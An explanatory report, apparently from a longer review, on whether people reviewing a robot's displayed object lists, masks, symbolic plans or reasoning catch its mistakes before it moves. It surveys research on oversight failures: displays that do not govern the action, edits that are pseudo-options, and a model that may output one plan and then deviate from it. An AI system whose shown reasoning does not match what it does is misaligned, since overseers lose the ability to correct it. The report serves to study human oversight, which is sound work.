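# Do people catch a robot's mistakes when it shows its object list, masks or plan before acting?

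## What a checkpoint is and what it takes for one to work

An embodied agent is a computer system that acts through a body, such as a robot arm or a wheeled base, in a real or simulated space. Many recent agents take typed or spoken requests in ordinary language and use neural networks to turn those requests and camera images into movement. Mistakes can break things or hurt people, so some designers make the agent show part of its working before it moves. It may show a list of relevant objects, a camera image with some pixels coloured in, a written plan or a passage of reasoning. Someone who spots a mistake there can stop the robot or correct it.

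An *intermediate representation* is something a person can read that an agent computes between its sensor input and its action. A *checkpoint* is a point before the action where a person sees an intermediate representation and can approve, stop or change it. Adding a display and an approve button is fairly easy, but whether the person catches mistakes depends on several separate things going right.

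### From image and instruction to movement

A robot arm's controller takes numbers as input. For an arm with a gripper, *Rethinking Intermediate Representation for VLM-based Robot Manipulation* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists a three-dimensional position, an orientation and whether the gripper is open or closed. A request like "put my mug in the fridge" contains none of these, so a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that handles pictures and text together, first turns the instruction L and the image I into an intermediate representation R. The paper writes this step as R = VLM(L, I). A solver then converts R into gripper positions. R may consist of skill words such as "cut", which most people could check, or of geometry such as keypoints and axes, which few could.

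Real systems often have more links than this. A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of outputs in these models, each closer to something a motor can carry out. The readable ones include plans in plain language, masks, trajectories (paths through space over time) and written reasoning. A *mask* marks the image pixels that belong to an object or region the agent treats as relevant. The chain ends with the raw action, a low-level command.

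Some designs leave no room for a checkpoint. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monolithic from hierarchical models. Some monolithic models use a single network to turn images and text into actions. Others have one part that interprets the scene and another that produces movement, but the parts exchange latent representations, which are learned numbers that a person can't read. Hierarchical models have a planner whose output a person can read and a separate executor that acts on it, so a checkpoint fits naturally between the two. A single network can also produce *embodied chain-of-thought*, which is reasoning in the form of text, boxes or paths that it outputs before the movement.

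How the designer connects the planner and executor matters as much as whether the output is readable. *RoboInter* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects them in three ways. In the implicit version, the executor only inherits the planner's trained network. In the explicit version, one system learns to produce both the intermediate representation and the action. In the modular version, the planner and executor are independent, and the executor works from the representation the planner supplies. A person who edits a plan can influence the robot's behaviour most directly in the modular version, though the executor there also receives camera images.

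Speed also limits where a checkpoint can go. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides a movement into segments that end at waypoints, and on the two-armed robot a segment lasts about a second at most. Nobody can sensibly approve a waypoint every second, so either people review the task or subtask instead, or the robot has to stop and wait.

### A mug, a closed fridge and three faults

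Suppose a one-armed robot stands in a kitchen and its owner says, "Put my mug in the fridge." There are two mugs on the counter, the owner's blue one and a guest's white one, with a glass jar just in front of them. The fridge is closed. Before it moves, the robot shows this on a tablet:

- an object list: mug, counter, fridge
- a mask: a coloured patch over the white mug
- a symbolic plan: PickUp(mug), Open(fridge), PutIn(mug, fridge), Close(fridge)

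A *symbolic plan* is a sequence of named actions on named objects. All three displays are faulty.

A robot's mask can cover the wrong mug. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reproduces a command log of a similar mistake, in which a robot arm moves to a fixed position, as if the red cube must be there, and grasps without checking the object's colour.

The list omits the jar. If the software that plans the arm's path avoids only the listed objects, the arm may knock the jar onto the floor.

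The plan contains the right actions in the wrong order. A *precondition* is something that must be true before an action can be carried out. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) formally defines the action of picking up a household object. The robot must be at the object's location, its hand must be empty, and the location must be open if it is something that opens. Afterwards the robot is holding the object, so its hand is no longer empty. The single-arm robot in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) cannot open a fridge door while holding a mug, because that also requires an empty hand. PickUp(mug) therefore makes a precondition of Open(fridge) false, and the robot gets stuck at its second step.

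Language models write plans like this. In an example from *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a model's plan for setting a breakfast table has a single gripper grab bread, then a milk carton, then a can of tuna, without releasing anything in between. *CAPE* (2022) lists the lack of a free hand as a precondition error and scores it as more difficult than a door that only needs opening. The robot with the mug would have to put it down, open the fridge and pick the mug up again.

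### Five conditions for a catch

A person catches a fault when they intervene and keep it from affecting the robot's movements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the person must detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the person must be able to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment. Four of the five conditions below follow this scheme. The other, that the robot must act on what it displays, is not listed separately in the scheme and may be the easiest to overlook for robots.

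**The fault is visible.** One display can show a fault that another doesn't. The word "mug" is correct for both mugs, so the mix-up is visible in the mask but not in the object list. The ordering fault appears only in the plan. The jar left off the list is harder to catch, because every item listed is correct. The owner can notice the omission only by comparing the list with the counter, so a remote operator who receives the list without a camera picture cannot notice it.

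**The display governs the action.** *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the displayed representation reflects the process that produces the action. Xie and colleagues explain how it can fail even when a planner passes its plan to an executor. The executor also receives the images and the instruction, and if those are enough to predict the right movement in training, it doesn't have to learn to use the plan. The owner might then move the mask to the blue mug and press approve, and the arm would still reach for the white one.

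*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". An editable display is also a pseudo-option if editing it doesn't change what the robot does. A working stop button still halts the arm when the display is unfaithful, but a person who presses it because of that display is guessing and may stop a robot that was about to do the right thing. Researchers can measure faithfulness without human participants by changing the displayed content and recording whether the robot's action changes.

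**The person looks at the relevant part for long enough.** *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor's analysis of computer security warnings, separates noticing a message from attending to it long enough to process it. It also describes habituation, in which a signal loses its effect as people see it repeatedly. An owner who has approved fifty correct masks may barely glance at the next one. Similarly, Sterz and colleagues argue that supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output or miss what it leaves out instead of checking it, also makes people less likely to look closely.

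**The person recognises the fault.** People can look straight at a fault and miss it. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) tracks people's eyes as they search images for armed individuals. A missed target is a search error if the person never looked directly at it, and a recognition error if they looked at it and misjudged it. In the kitchen, recognition depends on what the reviewer knows. The owner knows whose mug is whose, but a visitor might not. The ordering fault is probably harder for both to recognise, because people often pick up a mug and then open the fridge with their other hand, so the plan looks normal.

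**The person can correct it in time.** Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs, among other things, authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that fits the situation. If the tablet offers only "approve" and "stop", the owner can keep the wrong mug out of the fridge but cannot point to the right one or add the jar. If the arm starts moving three seconds after the plan appears, an owner who needs five seconds to read the plan cannot correct it before the arm moves.

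Write V, G, L, R and C for these conditions, in the order above. Over all the faults that a robot produces, the chance of a catch is

P(catch) = P(V) × P(G | V) × P(L | V, G) × P(R | V, G, L) × P(C | V, G, L, R)

The bar means "given that". P(V) is the share of faults that appear in the display. P(G | V) is the share of those visible faults for which the display steers the robot. P(L | V, G) is the share of those faults that the person looks at. P(R | V, G, L) is the share of the faults looked at that the person recognises as faults. The last factor is the share of recognised faults that the person corrects before the robot acts.

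Because the formula multiplies its factors, small losses add up. If every factor were 0.9, an invented figure, the product would be 0.59, and about four faults in ten would get through a checkpoint with no obviously weak part. The factors also affect one another. Displaying forty objects instead of three raises the chance that the jar appears but probably lowers the chance that anyone reads the whole list. It is therefore risky to multiply a factor from one study by a factor from a study that used a different display.

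Cranor warns that her steps are not strictly linear, since people skip some and repeat others. The same is true of a reviewer here, who may half-recognise a problem and be sure only after looking again. The product is still a valid way to account for the result, provided one counts the outcome of each step as it stands when the review ends.

### Detection, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

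The *error detection rate* is the share of faulty plans or representations that the reviewer stops or corrects. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound ones that the reviewer wrongly stops. Some papers use similar terms differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit" for accepting correct advice from an AI system and "false alarm" for accepting incorrect advice, in both cases after the person initially disagreed with the system. Letting a faulty plan through, which this report calls a miss, would resemble a false alarm in that paper's terms.

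In an invented example, a robot produces 200 plans, 10 of them faulty. The reviewer catches 60% of the faulty plans and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Reviewer stops | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound plans | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| All plans | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The reviewer catches 6 faults and lets 4 pass, so the share of faulty plans falls from 5% before review to 2.3% among the approved ones. The reviewer also stops 19 sound plans. Only 6 of the 25 stops are therefore justified, which gives a precision (the share of stops that are justified) of 24%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists the usual effects of low precision as wasted time, lower trust, and alarm fatigue, in which people start to ignore the alarms that matter. At a robot checkpoint, the reviewer may also "correct" a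 sound plan into a faulty one.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. The reviewer made 6 + 171 = 177 correct decisions out of 200, or 88.5%. A second reviewer who approves every plan without reading it is right 190 times, or 95%, and so scores higher while catching no faults. In general, if a fraction p of plans is faulty, approving everything gives an accuracy of 1 − p, which rises as faults become rarer.

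*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing automated judges for AI output, recommends measures that give both classes equal weight. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faulty and sound cases, so the working reviewer scores (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75% and the rubber stamp scores 50%. Youden's J, a related measure, is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.5 for the working reviewer and 0 for the rubber stamp.

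These measures ignore how rare the faults are, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out for medical image analysis. If only 2 of the 200 plans were faulty, the same reviewer would catch about one and stop about 20 sound plans, yet balanced accuracy would still be 75%. Anyone deciding whether to install a checkpoint needs both rates and an estimate of how often the robot makes mistakes.

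Reporting the detection rate alone is also not enough, because a reviewer can raise it just by stopping more plans. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to address this. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people tell faulty from sound, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error. In the standard model, sensitivity is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer above has a d′ of about 1.53. With the same d′ but more suspicion, the same person might stop 30% of sound plans and catch 84% of faulty ones. They would then catch two or three more faults but stop 57 sound plans instead of 19.

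### Which evidence bears on which condition

No single kind of study covers the whole chain.

| Kind of evidence | Conditions it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System demonstrations | Which faults are visible; whether a correction is possible | Whether an ordinary user would notice |
| Model tests that alter the display | Whether the display governs the action | Everything about the person |
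| Oracle corrections | Whether a right correction improves the action | Looking and recognising |
| Experiments in which people judge plans or perception | Looking and recognising, usually together; false alarms | Often whether the display governs a real robot |
| Trials with operators of unmanned vehicles | Looking, recognising and acting under time pressure | How far the results carry over to household robots |
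| Research on automation bias | Mainly looking and checking | How far the results carry over to masks and robot plans |

An *oracle correction* comes from the simulator's ground truth or from the researchers, rather than from a person who had to notice the fault. It is questionable evidence that human review works, because it skips the two conditions that depend most on human attention and judgement.

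Human experiments have the opposite gap. If researchers plant only visible faults and provide a reject button that always works, the detection rate they measure depends only on whether participants look at the right place and recognise the fault. If 75% look at the right place and 80% of those recognise the fault, the detection rate is 60%. With the same rates in a kitchen where 80% of faults are visible, the display governs the action in 90% of those cases and the owner corrects 90% of the faults they recognise, the overall catch rate would be about 39%. These numbers are also invented, but the rate drops because catching a fault in the kitchen requires more steps to succeed.

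Such experiments also need many trials when faults are rare. If one plan in twenty is faulty, a participant who reviews twenty plans sees one fault on average. Even with ten faults, catching 6 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%. Researchers therefore have good reason to plant faults more often than a working robot would make them, but this may well make participants more watchful than an owner would be in everyday use.

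## Robots that show which objects and features they consider relevant

An object list like the one on the kitchen tablet can come from a language model. The idea grew out of imitation learning, in which a person steers a robot through a task a few times and a neural network, called a policy, learns to turn what the robot observes into similar movements. A few demonstrations rarely make clear which details matter. From one recording of somebody fetching an orange, a robot could learn to grab objects in general, to grab oranges, or to hand oranges to people. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, had a language model pick out the relevant objects from a written instruction. A person can read and edit the list before the robot learns from it.

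### From an instruction to a masked image

The method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), has four steps:

1. Software turns the camera image into text, namely a list of the objects in view and where they are.
2. A language model receives this list and the instruction, and selects the objects and properties that matter for the task.
3. An image editor turns the selection back into a picture. In the simulated experiments this is a mask with ones where a relevant object is and zeros everywhere else.
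4. The policy learns from demonstrations in which it receives the masked picture instead of the original.

In training, the policy π minimises the average of ‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖², where s is the camera image, ℓ the instruction, f the first three steps, and a the demonstrator's action. The instruction reaches the policy only through f, so the mask ought to govern what the robot does. If the mask leaves out the jar, the policy has no information about a jar. (An appendix to the paper muddies this a little, because it describes a network that takes in the original image as well.)

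Peng and colleagues ran most of their experiments in VIMA, a simulated tabletop with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. For each instruction, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about every type, colour and texture, 110 questions in all. The answers determined which practice scenes the policy trained on, so the checkpoint comes before training, much earlier than the one on the kitchen tablet. Somebody who adds "pan" to the list gets a policy that has practised with pans, but does not approve any particular movement.

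### How the lists compared with human ones

Eighteen people from around MIT took part in the comparison. In one condition they typed the relevant features into a file themselves, with the full list of options in front of them. In the other, GPT-4's answers were already in the file, and participants were told they could change or accept them. Half the participants began with each condition.

The researchers measured only the time participants spent on their work, and participants took significantly less time when they started from GPT-4's answers. The researchers then trained policies on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested each one on 20 scenes. Policies that used a feature list from GPT-4, people or both beat ordinary imitation learning at every number of demonstrations. GPT-4's unedited lists did about as well as the edited ones.

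The paper also describes GPT-4's lists as similar to those that people design, but it gives no score for the overlap. Several of the pre-filled lists in its appendix contain mistakes. For "something I can drink water out of", GPT-4 listed the bowl and the container but not the pan, which is in the researchers' answer key. For fetching whichever letter comes earliest in the alphabet, it left out V, which is the right answer when no other letter is on the table. For vowels with multiple colours, it included plain yellow.

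The lists contained real faults, and the 18 participants were allowed to fix them. The paper doesn't report how many participants restored the missing pan, so it gives no error detection rate. Edited and unedited lists had similar success, which could mean either that people missed the omissions or that the omissions hardly affected the average. The paper nonetheless recommends the human-edited version for high-stakes decisions.

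People leave things out too. Three of the researchers wrote the answer key, and for one task their list of consonants contains G, M, R and V but omits T, which GPT-4's list includes. A participant who changed GPT-4's list to match the key would have made it worse.

The team also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Spot learned to bring fruit and to throw away a drink from one demonstration of each, and the team then tested it with new objects and distractors such as brushes and drills. They report that it completed both tasks consistently but give no success rate. Most failures came from the step that turns the image into text, where the software outlined an object but couldn't describe it well. This happens before the language model selects anything, so a reviewer who sees only the final list can't tell whether a missing object was badly described or judged irrelevant.

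### Inferring what the list left out

Instructions rarely mention everything the user cares about. For example, a user teaching a robot to throw away a can might steer it straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The instruction mentions neither object, so LGA drops both, and the policy receives two different movements to copy for the same reduced picture.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, use this contradiction as a signal. Their system looks for pairs of demonstrations whose paths differ by more than a set distance although their reduced pictures are identical. It then gives GPT-4 the objects that the two scenes share and those that differ, and prompts it to list preferences that might explain the different paths, such as "avoid electronics", with a probability for each.

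The system then computes the entropy of the explanations' probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one explanation dominates and high when several are about equally likely. If the entropy is below the paper's threshold of 1.0, the system adopts the leading explanation; if it is above, the system asks the user. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.64, so the system adopts the leading explanation. Three explanations at one third each give 1.10, so it asks. In both cases, the language model then writes a new feature list that takes the preference into account.

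In simulation, the researchers tested nine preferences that the instructions didn't mention, such as keeping away from a hot stove. Policies that used the inferred preference tended to succeed more often than plain LGA, but with five test scenes per preference, the difference was statistically significant for only four of the nine. A Spot robot learned to walk around a laptop after demonstrations that involved only a drill, but the paper again gives no success rate.

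Peng and colleagues had 12 participants compare two ways to step in: editing GPT-4's feature list, or stating a preference in a sentence. Participants found stating a preference much less effortful and frustrating, and rated their own performance about the same with both methods. The researchers acknowledge that this is what one would expect. Policies trained on the stated preferences also did better than policies trained without asking anyone.

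The scoring can't measure whether people catch mistakes, though, because the researchers treated the lists that participants edited by hand as the ground truth. If a participant overlooked a missing object, the omission was counted as correct. The finding about effort also weakens the case for checkpoints somewhat. If users prefer to state a preference and move on, they may not review the list that the language model builds from it.

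The method can also miss relevant objects because it needs a pair of demonstrations that conflict. If the kitchen robot's owner has never steered it around anything fragile, there is no conflict to detect, and the jar stays off the list.

### Masks that remove everything else

In LGA, the mask determines what the policy receives. Several 2026 systems apply the same principle to ready-made vision-language-action models, which tend to make mistakes on crowded tables.

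*LENS* (2026) has a vision-language model choose the relevant objects, then generates a new image that contains only those. Because the task is short, the system chooses only once, at the start. *CodeGraphVLP* (2026) chooses again for each subtask and blacks out every pixel that doesn't belong to an object the planner has marked as relevant. Both systems send the selection straight to the image editor without asking a person to approve it.

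*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with the full image and paints over specific distractors. For "put spoon on towel", it protects the spoon, the towel and the robot, and removes objects such as forks and spatulas. A jar that nobody listed stays in view, because the system removes only what it has identified as a distractor. In *LENS* and *CodeGraphVLP*, the same jar disappears from the image.

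The system can erase the wrong object. Segmentation software, which outlines objects in images, may label a spatula as a spoon with a confidence of 0.6 and as a spatula with a confidence of 0.9. Song and colleagues subtract the spatula score from the spoon score, and the negative result counts against the spatula when the system decides which object is the real spoon. With 18 similar-looking distractors on the table, the robot succeeded 43.0% of the time without filtering and 77.5% with it. When the researchers switched off the steps that distinguish spoons from spatulas, success fell to 65.0%, because the system sometimes erased the real spoon from the image.

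Filtering also doesn't always help. The robot was consistently worse at putting a carrot on a plate with filtering than without it. The researchers suspect that the policy used the surrounding objects as points of reference.

With a hard filter, editing the mask changes the policy's input directly. Someone who adds the jar to the list in *LENS* puts it back into the image, though the arm may still hit it, depending on what the policy learned about obstacles. Song and colleagues' system spends about 4.9 seconds preparing the cleaned image before the first movement, which is a natural time for review. It then reuses the cleaned background throughout the task, so if somebody moves a distractor afterwards, the image no longer matches the table. The researchers tested all of this in simulation and did not have anyone inspect the masks.

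### Masks that guide attention

A mask can also highlight objects without hiding the rest. *ROBOGROUND* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to produce one mask for the object to pick up and one for the place to put it. The system adds these masks to the policy's camera image as extra channels, alongside red, green and blue. Later in the network, some units attend only to the masked regions, while others cover the whole image. The policy still receives the instruction.

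With masks, the robot completed 30.5% of simulated tasks that identified the object by its appearance, compared with 13.8% for the best system without them. A standard measure of mask quality divides the area that two masks share by the total area they cover. Huang and colleagues' masks averaged 48.2% when compared with the correct masks, up from 13.2% before they adapted the model to the task. The gripper nevertheless touched the right object in 76% to 89% of pick-and-place attempts. Many imperfect masks were evidently good enough, so a reviewer who rejected every ragged mask would stop many sound attempts.

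In a smaller experiment, the researchers also replaced the predicted masks with perfect ones from the simulator. Success rose by 4 to 8 percentage points depending on the type of instruction, for example from 40% to 48% on the appearance tasks. With 50 test runs per type, that is two to four extra successes. This suggests that even a person who corrected every mask perfectly would have prevented only a modest share of this robot's failures.

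Editing the mask would probably affect the arm's movement somewhat, because the policy receives the mask at two points, but the policy could still use the full image and the original wording. Experiments that alter masks and record what the robot does are covered later. The system makes its masks only once, at the start, so if the mug moves before the gripper reaches it, the mask marks an empty patch of counter. No person inspected the masks during these tests.

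In *RoboMP-DINOv2*, Qi and Yang (2026) compared filters and guides on the same simulated task of putting a can in its place. In one version the path was clear, and in another an obstacle might block it. In the version with the obstacle, the masks covered the can and its destination but not the obstacle. All the policies that used masks got the same ones.

| What the policy receives | Clear path | With obstacle | With obstacle and added clutter |
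|---|---|---|---|
| Selected objects and robot arm only, as a flat image | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected objects and robot arm only, as 3D points | 84% | 7% | 3% |
| Whole image, no mask | 82% | 75% | 52% |
| Whole image, mask as an extra channel (adapted from RoboGround) | 82% | 77% | 3% |
| Whole image, mask as a learned marker (Qi and Yang's design) | 86% | 83% | 80% |

When an obstacle is left unmasked, the 3D filter's success rate drops from 84% to 7%, even though its masks of the can and destination are as good as before. A reviewer who checked only whether the mask covered the right can would have approved nearly all of those failures.

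More surprisingly, the policy in the fourth row fell to 3% once there was clutter, even though it had the whole image, including the obstacle. Qi and Yang adapted only part of RoboGround, so the original system might perform differently, and they don't isolate the cause of the drop. Still, the result shows that keeping the full image doesn't guarantee that the policy will use what lies outside the mask.

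### Masks predicted alongside the action

In some systems the mask is an output, so changing it may have little or no effect on what the robot does. In *MOSAIC*, Shi, Mahdavian and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model to produce separate masks for the target, the destination and obstacles as it acts. These three masks look well suited to a checkpoint display because they distinguish what the robot will grab from what it should avoid, and the jar would have its own colour.

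The network's design is less encouraging, because the part that produces movements doesn't use the obstacle mask. It uses a set of internal numbers for each role, and a separate component draws the masks from those same numbers. The system does use the target and destination masks to select depth measurements, which it condenses into 17 units of information per role and passes to the last six layers of the action network. Shi and colleagues found that this format didn't suit obstacles, so they trained the network's attention to favour nearby obstacles instead.

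Edits to the two masks would therefore have different effects. Moving the target mask to the blue mug would change the depth information, but the internal numbers would still encode the white mug, and nobody has reported what the arm does when the two conflict. As the paper describes the system, painting the jar into the obstacle mask would change only the picture on the screen, so the owner would have used what section 1 called a pseudo-option.

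A mask that is wrong from the start may reflect wrong internal numbers, which do affect the movement. When the researchers took obstacles out of the mask training, success in cluttered scenes fell from 55.4% to 52.7%. A missing obstacle in the display could therefore be a reason to press stop, even where drawing it in has no effect.

The full system completed 57.8% of tasks in cluttered scenes, compared with 52.7% for the same model without the additions. Its collision rate also rose, from 39.7% to 44.8%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the robot attempting and finishing more tasks among obstacles, which gives it more chances to hit something. A robot that displays its obstacles is not necessarily better at avoiding them. People reviewed and corrected the masks in the real-world training data, but Shi and colleagues do not report anyone checking the masks that the finished system produced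 before moving.

*Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need masks once training is over. It first trains a network to forecast how the masks of the robot and the objects will change over the next few frames. A second round of training teaches the network to act and rewards only correct actions, so its internal features may stop resembling masks. In use, the network takes ordinary camera images and acts from those features. A designer could decode a forecast mask for a person to look at, but editing it wouldn't change the features that drive the arm.

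Lou and colleagues also built a version that draws the future masks and then computes the action from them, so editing a mask could plausibly change what the robot does. On simulated household tasks, this version succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a version with the same camera that skipped the drawing and used internal features. They attribute the gap to errors in the drawn masks carrying over into the action. The two versions also produce actions differently, so the 11-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the readable step. Still, designers who care mainly about success rates have a reason to leave that step out, though the tests didn't include a human reviewer, who might have closed the gap.

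### What a correct-looking display leaves out

A reader can spot a wrong entry, such as plain yellow on a list of multicoloured textures, more easily than an omission, such as the missing pan or the jar in the kitchen. Showing the rejected objects next to the accepted ones could make omissions easier to see. Participants in the first LGA study more or less had this, since the file contained every possible feature, but they had to read through 110 entries to benefit from it. Song and colleagues' system could colour in the regions it is about to erase. Neither approach helps with an object that the software never detected, because it would be neither accepted nor rejected. The experiments on checking a robot's perception address whether people notice such gaps by looking at the scene.

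Even a complete and accurate mask doesn't reveal what the robot is going to do. LGA's simulated tasks include sweeping a block without touching a pan. Both objects are relevant, so the mask marks both with ones, and a reviewer can't tell which object the robot will push. MOSAIC's separate colours would solve that problem but not others. In one of Qi and Yang's tasks, the robot should take the pot off the stove if the stove light is green and put butter in the pot if it is red. The mask includes the pot in both cases, so the pot's presence doesn't show which action the robot will take. RoboGround touched the correct object with its gripper in 78.5% of the appearance tasks but completed only 30.5% of them, so many failures happened after the robot had found the correct object.

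Whether a mask is correct can also depend on what the owner wants. Leaving a drill out of the mask is a mistake if the owner wants the robot to keep away from electronics, but not if the owner doesn't care.

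## Robots that show a plan or a chain of reasoning

A symbolic plan shows what the robot will do with each object, which a mask does not. Embodied chain-of-thought adds written reasons and also marks the camera image.

### From a scene description to a symbolic plan

To get a symbolic plan out of a language model, a designer puts a description of the scene, a list of the robot's skills and the instruction into one prompt. Other software writes the scene description from the camera image. In the kitchen, the prompt might contain:

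- Scene: blue_mug, white_mug and jar on the counter; fridge closed; gripper empty
- Skills: PickUp(object), PutDown(object), Open(container), PutIn(object, container), Close(container)
- Instruction: put my mug in the fridge

The language model generates the plan piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. A small program then matches each line to a skill on the list and runs the skills in order. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier robots in which a language model splits the task into steps and separate, previously trained controllers carry them out.

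The skill list ensures that the robot has a skill called Open, but not that the robot can use it at that moment. Most text about kitchens is about people with two hands, so a language model could easily write a plan to pick up the mug and then open the fridge, even for a robot with one hand.

A program can check the order if each skill comes with its preconditions, the facts that it makes true and the facts that it makes false:

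| Skill | Must be true before (Pre) | Becomes true (Add) | Stops being true (Del) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickUp(x) | HandEmpty, OnCounter(x) | Holding(x) | HandEmpty, OnCounter(x) |
| Open(fridge) | HandEmpty, Closed(fridge) | IsOpen(fridge) | Closed(fridge) |
| PutIn(x, fridge) | Holding(x), IsOpen(fridge) | In(x, fridge), HandEmpty | Holding(x) |
| Close(fridge) | HandEmpty, IsOpen(fridge) | Closed(fridge) | IsOpen(fridge) |

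Let s₀ be the set of facts that are true at the start, and aᵢ the i-th step of the plan. The robot can carry out step i if Pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁. The facts afterwards are

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ Del(aᵢ)) ∪ Add(aᵢ)

The program removes the facts that the skill makes false and adds those it makes true. The plan is valid if every step passes and the goal holds at the end.

The kitchen tablet's plan fails this check at its second step, because PickUp(mug) has crossed out HandEmpty. For the goal In(blue_mug, fridge) and Closed(fridge), a valid plan is:

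Open(fridge), PickUp(blue_mug), PutIn(blue_mug, fridge), Close(fridge)

This check finds the ordering fault but not the other two. If the language model also wrote the goal as In(white_mug, fridge), a plan for the guest's mug passes every test. The jar doesn't appear in any skill in the table, so a plan that ends with the jar on the floor is valid too. The check also depends on the table's author getting each row right. If the row for Open(fridge) lacked HandEmpty, the tablet's original plan would pass.

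Specific names help the human reviewer too, since PickUp(white_mug) would reveal the mix-up that PickUp(mug) hides.

### Reasoning before every movement

Zawalski and colleagues moved the plan into the same network that controls the arm. Their embodied chain-of-thought model, ECoT, dates from July 2024. For each movement, it outputs the following before the numbers that drive the arm:

1. the task in different words
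2. a plan
3. the current subtask, with a short reason
4. a direction, such as "move left"
5. the position of the gripper in the image
6. the names of the objects in view, with a box around each

ECoT's training examples were existing recordings of robot arms, labeled by other models rather than by hand. Google's Gemini 1.0 received the instruction, a description of the scene and the movements the robot had made, and wrote a plan and explanations to fit. ECoT therefore learned from explanations written after the robot had moved, which is a reason to be a little wary of them.

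Adding reasoning raised the same base model's success rate on a real arm from 44% to 66% of trials. With a camera position unlike those in the training data, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. A version that reasoned only about the plan and subtasks scored 48% in both settings, so much of the improvement came from the boxes, directions and gripper positions. These are also the parts that a reviewer can compare directly with the scene.

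In one failed run, the robot was told to pick up the screwdriver, but the model had labelled a hammer "screwdriver" and the arm reached for the hammer. Somebody watching the labelled boxes could have stopped it, but the researchers use the case as an example of diagnosing a failure afterwards. They also warn that the model could output one plan and then deviate from it, although in practice they found that its reasoning and actions often matched.

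The researchers then tested corrections on three of the hardest kinds of task, where the robot on its own succeeded 32% of the time. A human operator could interrupt once per run and say something like "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot continued from the new version. The paper reports that this raised success by 48%. It writes percentage-point differences as percentages elsewhere, so this probably means a rise from 32% to 80%, though a relative increase would mean a rise to about 47%. Two VLA models without visible reasoning received the remark as a changed instruction and benefited less.

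Here a person corrected a real robot, but this is weak evidence about checkpoints because the operator stepped in during the run, with the arm in view. One of the paper's sample remarks is "release the mushroom now!", which sounds like a reaction to the gripper rather than to the text. The researchers also don't report how often the operator missed a fault or interrupted a run that was going well. The robot failed two times in three without help, so the operator had good reason to stay alert.

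### Drawing a path

Words are a clumsy way to describe a movement. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, had their robot reason with depth and paths instead. From an image I and an instruction T, their model outputs a coarse depth map d, then a path τ for the gripper, then the action a:

p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) × p(τ | I, T, d) × p(a | I, T, d, τ)

The path has at most five points, starting with the gripper's current position. A screen can show it as a line on the camera image, and the user can draw a different line. For the kitchen robot, a line ending at the white mug would be easy to spot.

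The system paints a user's line onto the image to make a new image I⁺, rather than substituting the line for τ in the formula. The model then outputs the action from p(a | I⁺, T), without using the depth map or its own path. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the robot isn't using its spatial reasoning in this mode, and they found that it couldn't follow drawn paths for more complicated tasks. The arm often followed the line across the image but drifted towards or away from the camera, because a flat line doesn't specify depth. The gripper could therefore hit the jar even if the owner had drawn a path around it.

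The researchers tested drawn paths with a clean bowl and a dirty bowl. They told the robot to "pick up the bowl", let it choose one, and then steered it to the other. Over 15 trials, drawn paths scored 75%, reworded instructions about 42%, and reworded instructions to a competing model about 13%. The 75%, which the paper calls a success rate, is an average of partial scores, with 0.5 for heading to the right bowl, 0.85 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. With a drawn path, the arm headed the right way in nearly all trials but lifted the right bowl in only about half.

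Ten participants supplied the reworded instructions. The paper doesn't identify who drew the paths. In either case, the test required the robot to switch bowls, so nobody had to notice that the predicted path was wrong. In another part of the study, participants cast more than 1,000 votes on which model's path best fitted an instruction. They preferred MolmoAct's, but choosing the better of two paths is easier than noticing that a single path is bad.

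### Marks that change the reasoning

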